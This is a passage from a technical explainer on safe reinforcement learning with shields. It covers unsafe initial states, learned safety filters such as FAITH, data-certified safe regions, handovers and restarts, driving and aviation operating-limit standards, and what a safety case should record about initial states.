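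The method, *feasibility-guided exploration*, draws some episodes from the original reset distribution, some from starts that the classifier rejects as impossible, and some from possible starts where the policy does badly. If the agent survives a start that looked impossible, the program adds that start to the record of safe ones. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover from a narrow gap between two platforms. The method eventually devoted a third of its samples to the gap, and the robot learned to stay safe there, while a robot trained with a competing method did not. Across the tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult starts than the best existing method.

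One approach is to calculate safety rates only over possible starts, meaning those from which at least one of the compared methods was safe. This is fairer than an overall rate, but the result depends on which methods are compared. Adding a method that is safe from starts where all the others failed lowers the others' rates. The approach also requires a deterministic environment, because a drone flying in random gusts of wind, for example, may stay safe once by luck.

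### Keeping them and changing the goal

Designers can also keep unsafe starts and give the agent a different goal for them. The agent maximizes its reward without violating the specification from a winning state, but minimizes the severity of the violation from a losing one. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes this switch because the original constraint cannot be satisfied from a losing state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that learn from stored data.

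Zhang and colleagues achieve both goals with one formula. A task policy proposes an action a₀, and a second network, the safety filter, replaces it with an action a that minimizes

‖a − a₀‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ).

Q(s, a) estimates the worst future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. It is positive if a violation is unavoidable, and δ is a safety margin. If some actions satisfy Q + δ ≤ 0, the second term can be zero, and with a large enough λ the filter chooses the one closest to a₀. If no action does, the filter chooses one whose estimated violation exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions, so a large λ keeps the violation near the minimum. For the point on a line, D is 2, so λ = 400 would limit the excess to 0.01. The filter therefore always has an action to choose, but it has no formal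 guarantee because both its network and Q are learned.

The filter works like a soft constraint, and λ has to be large enough. The table shows results for the point on a line, separately for the two kinds of start. The overshoot is how far the point goes past the limit. Integrating over the losing starts gives a smallest possible average overshoot of 0.15.

| Controller | Safe runs from winning starts | Average overshoot from losing starts |
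|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 100% | 0.1499 |
| FAITH | 100% | 0.1499 |
| FAITH without practice runs by its backup policy | 83.9% | 0.1505 |
| FAITH with λ limited to a quarter | 0.01% | 0.3313 |

Reporting the two kinds of start separately reveals a difference in the third row that a single safety rate would have hidden. The backup policy is meant to keep violations as small as possible, and its practice runs supply data for estimating Q. Without these runs, the controller became less reliable from starts where it could have been safe, but the overshoot from losing starts hardly changed. The 83.9% is an average over three training runs that differed widely, so the loss may come mostly from one of them.

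Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot to keep out of a zone that represents people, even after a push. They could not calculate which pushes the robot could survive, so they examined the cases in which every method failed, but did not claim that those cases were impossible. In these cases, the robot's maximum depth in the zone averaged 0.153 with FAITH, compared with 0.253 without a filter and 0.165 to 0.175 with a conventional safety filter. After a hard push, the robot with FAITH gave up its balance and fell away from the zone. FAITH's small advantage over the conventional filter could be due to chance, because the depth varied greatly between episodes. Depth also does not measure the force of the impact or the risk of injury.

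### Growing a certified region

A physical robot can't crash thousands of times while it learns, so its engineers may begin with a small region they trust to be safe and enlarge it as data come in. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this without letting lucky samples make the region too large.

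Their certified region is an *(N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside it for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under the current shield, and the program records what happens. These are the growing data.
2. The program starts with every state that isn't in violation. Using the growing data, it removes the states from which it cannot establish N-step safety, and repeats this until no more drop out. The remaining states are the candidate region.
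3. The program collects new data in independent runs. It never uses these certifying data to train the agent or to choose the region.
4. Using only the certifying data, the program repeats the safety test once for the whole candidate. If every state passes and the candidate contains the current region, it becomes the new region.

The two datasets have to be separate because the search keeps states that look safe in the growing data, and among many doubtful states, some will look safe there by luck. Those states would look safe again if the program tested them on the same data.

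At a confidence level of 95%, an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing the final test. Fewer than 95% of accepted regions may still be safe, because that share also depends on how many candidates are unsafe. If all of them were, every acceptance would be a mistake. The risk also grows with repeated updates. With 20 unsafe candidates and fresh data each time, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each at 99.75% would keep that chance below 5%. Hashimoto and colleagues leave control of this accumulated risk to future work, and they warn against reusing certification data for later candidates without a further statistical argument.

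Collecting the certifying data safely is also difficult. The runs must follow a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the data being collected, so the engineer can't use the latest shield. The engineer could use the original shield, but it would keep the system inside the original region, where the data are least informative about the newly added states. Conclusions about unvisited states are still possible because the method assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear combination of known features. If the features are badly chosen, those conclusions may be wrong.

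Growing a safe region also requires a safe region to start from. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a non-empty initial region with a working shield, and their program ends or resets the run whenever the system is outside the current region. They leave open how to find this initial region. For the cart, an engineer could start with states where it stands still in front of the barrier, then add states where it moves slowly.

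The researchers tested their shield on a modified version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They trained two kinds of learning agent 30 times each, with and without the shield.

| Agent | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| Deep Q-learning, shield | 30 | 28 |
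| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 | 20 |

SARSA, a simpler learning method, reached the goal less often with the shield than without it, probably because the shield restricted the fast movements needed to climb out. Even with 30 safe runs out of 30, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Every run started at rest near the bottom of the valley, so the experiment provides little evidence about unsafe starts.

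A guarantee for N steps is weaker than the one an ordinary shield gives by induction. With N = 1 and ε = 1%, the system could have up to a 1% chance of leaving the region at every step, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 steps is only 37%. Growing the region also changes the shield during training. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one if the shield's interventions stay fixed. To rely on this result, an engineer would have to stop enlarging the region at some point and let the agent finish training.

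### Starts that the operator can choose

If the operator can choose when to begin, the program can block the run until the state is in W. Often the simplest condition is that the system starts at rest. A cart standing still in front of the barrier is in W at any distance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the humanoid also starts at rest outside the protected zone, so it can always stay safe by not moving.

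The check has to allow for measurement error. If the distance reading can be off by one unit, a cart read as (7, 4) may actually be at (6, 4), which is a losing state, so the program should accept speed 4 only when the distance reading is at least 8. The check also has to apply to the cart's state when the shield takes over. If the program accepts a cart at (7, 4) but activates the shield one step later, a cart that held its speed will already be at (3, 4), which is also a losing state.

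Refusing to start the agent is safe only if the system stays safe without it. This is true of a parked cart, but a water tank with an open valve keeps filling while the program waits for better conditions. The engineer therefore needs a separate mechanism to put the tank into a safe state first.

### Starts that nobody chooses

A shield may have to start while the system is already in motion. Suppose a person is driving the cart and hands over control at (5, 4). The program can decline the handover, but if the driver has already let go, declining doesn't stop the cart.

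The engineer can reduce this problem by running the shield's calculations in the background while the person drives, so the program can announce in advance whether it could take over. If the handover takes one step and the driver might accelerate during it, a cart at speed 4 could reach speed 5 and move five units closer. It would then need more than 10 units to stop, so the program should offer to take over only from a distance of at least 16. Without the delay, 7 would be enough. Once the distance falls below 16, the program can warn the driver that a safe handover is no longer guaranteed.

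A restart after a fault creates a different problem, because the shield may have lost its memory. If the water tank's shield restarts with the tank nearly full and the valve open, it can't determine whether it may close the valve at once or has to wait. It could if each valve movement were recorded in storage that survives a power failure, with a clock that keeps running. A shield that calculates speed from earlier positions has the same problem, because it has only one position after a restart.

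If the system must run from some unsafe initial states, the fallback action becomes part of normal operation. Engineers should test it from those states as thoroughly as they test the shield from states in W.

### The risk over all starts

A shield with a risk of at most 1% from safe starts does not limit the risk to 1% over all starts. Let q be the share of unsafe starts and p the limit for the others. If a violation from an unsafe start may be certain, the overall limit is

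q · 1 + (1 − q) · p.

With q = 0.02 and p = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 + 0.0098 = 0.0298, nearly three times the stated 1%. About two thirds of this comes from the unsafe starts, so even a perfect shield for the other 98% of starts would leave a limit of 2%.

The number 1 in the formula is a worst case. If the fallback action limits the risk from unsafe starts to 40%, the overall limit falls to 1.78%.

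An effective start check helps more. If it detects 95% of unsafe starts and accepts all safe ones, only about 0.1% of the accepted starts are unsafe, and the overall limit is 1.1%. This applies only if the operator can turn away the rejected starts.

The share of unsafe starts, q, has to be estimated from starts like those in deployment, not from a reset distribution chosen for convenience. If an operator has observed 100 deployment-like starts and none was unsafe, q could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and the overall limit would then be about 4%.

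### Operating limits in cars and aircraft

Automated driving has established terms for the conditions under which a system may run and for what it should do when it can't continue. SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the conditions for which a system is designed, such as road type, weather and time of day, its *operational design domain*. A *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires certain conditions to be met before the system can be activated. If the driver then fails to respond to a request to take over, the system performs a manoeuvre intended to minimize risk.

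An operational design domain is usually much coarser than a winning region. A car may be on a permitted road in good weather but too close to the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision. For the cart, a domain of "dry track, speed up to 5" contains both (7, 4) and (5, 4). A minimal risk condition also doesn't help if the system can't reach it in time. At (5, 4), the cart would hit the barrier before it could stop.

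In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify and switches to a trusted recovery function when necessary. Like a shield with a backup controller, this approach depends on the initial state. The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible, so it cannot assure safety if it first becomes active after that point.

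Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a similar structure for AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. For a system like the cart, the proof must also specify which initial states it covers. A verifier can prove that braking is safe from (7, 4), but it can't establish that the real cart is there and not at (5, 4), because that depends on sensors. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

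### What a safety case should record

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a shielded agent, its section on initial states should contain:

- the starting region for which the guarantee holds, the version of the model and specification behind it, and the confidence level if it comes from data;
- how the program measures the initial state, with the largest error and delay that the check allows for;
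- the situations in which the system can refuse to start, and what keeps it safe while it waits;
- the situations in which it can't refuse, including handovers and restarts, and the results of testing the fallback action from them;
- the estimated share of unsafe starts in deployment, with its upper limit and the source of the data;
- the risk from safe starts, the risk and severity from unsafe ones, and the overall limit;
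- any weaker rule that applies to particular starts, with its approval.

The operator should log the initial state of every run, including runs the program refused. A new route or a different driver can change the share of unsafe starts even if the shield stays the same, and the operator then needs to recalculate the overall limit.
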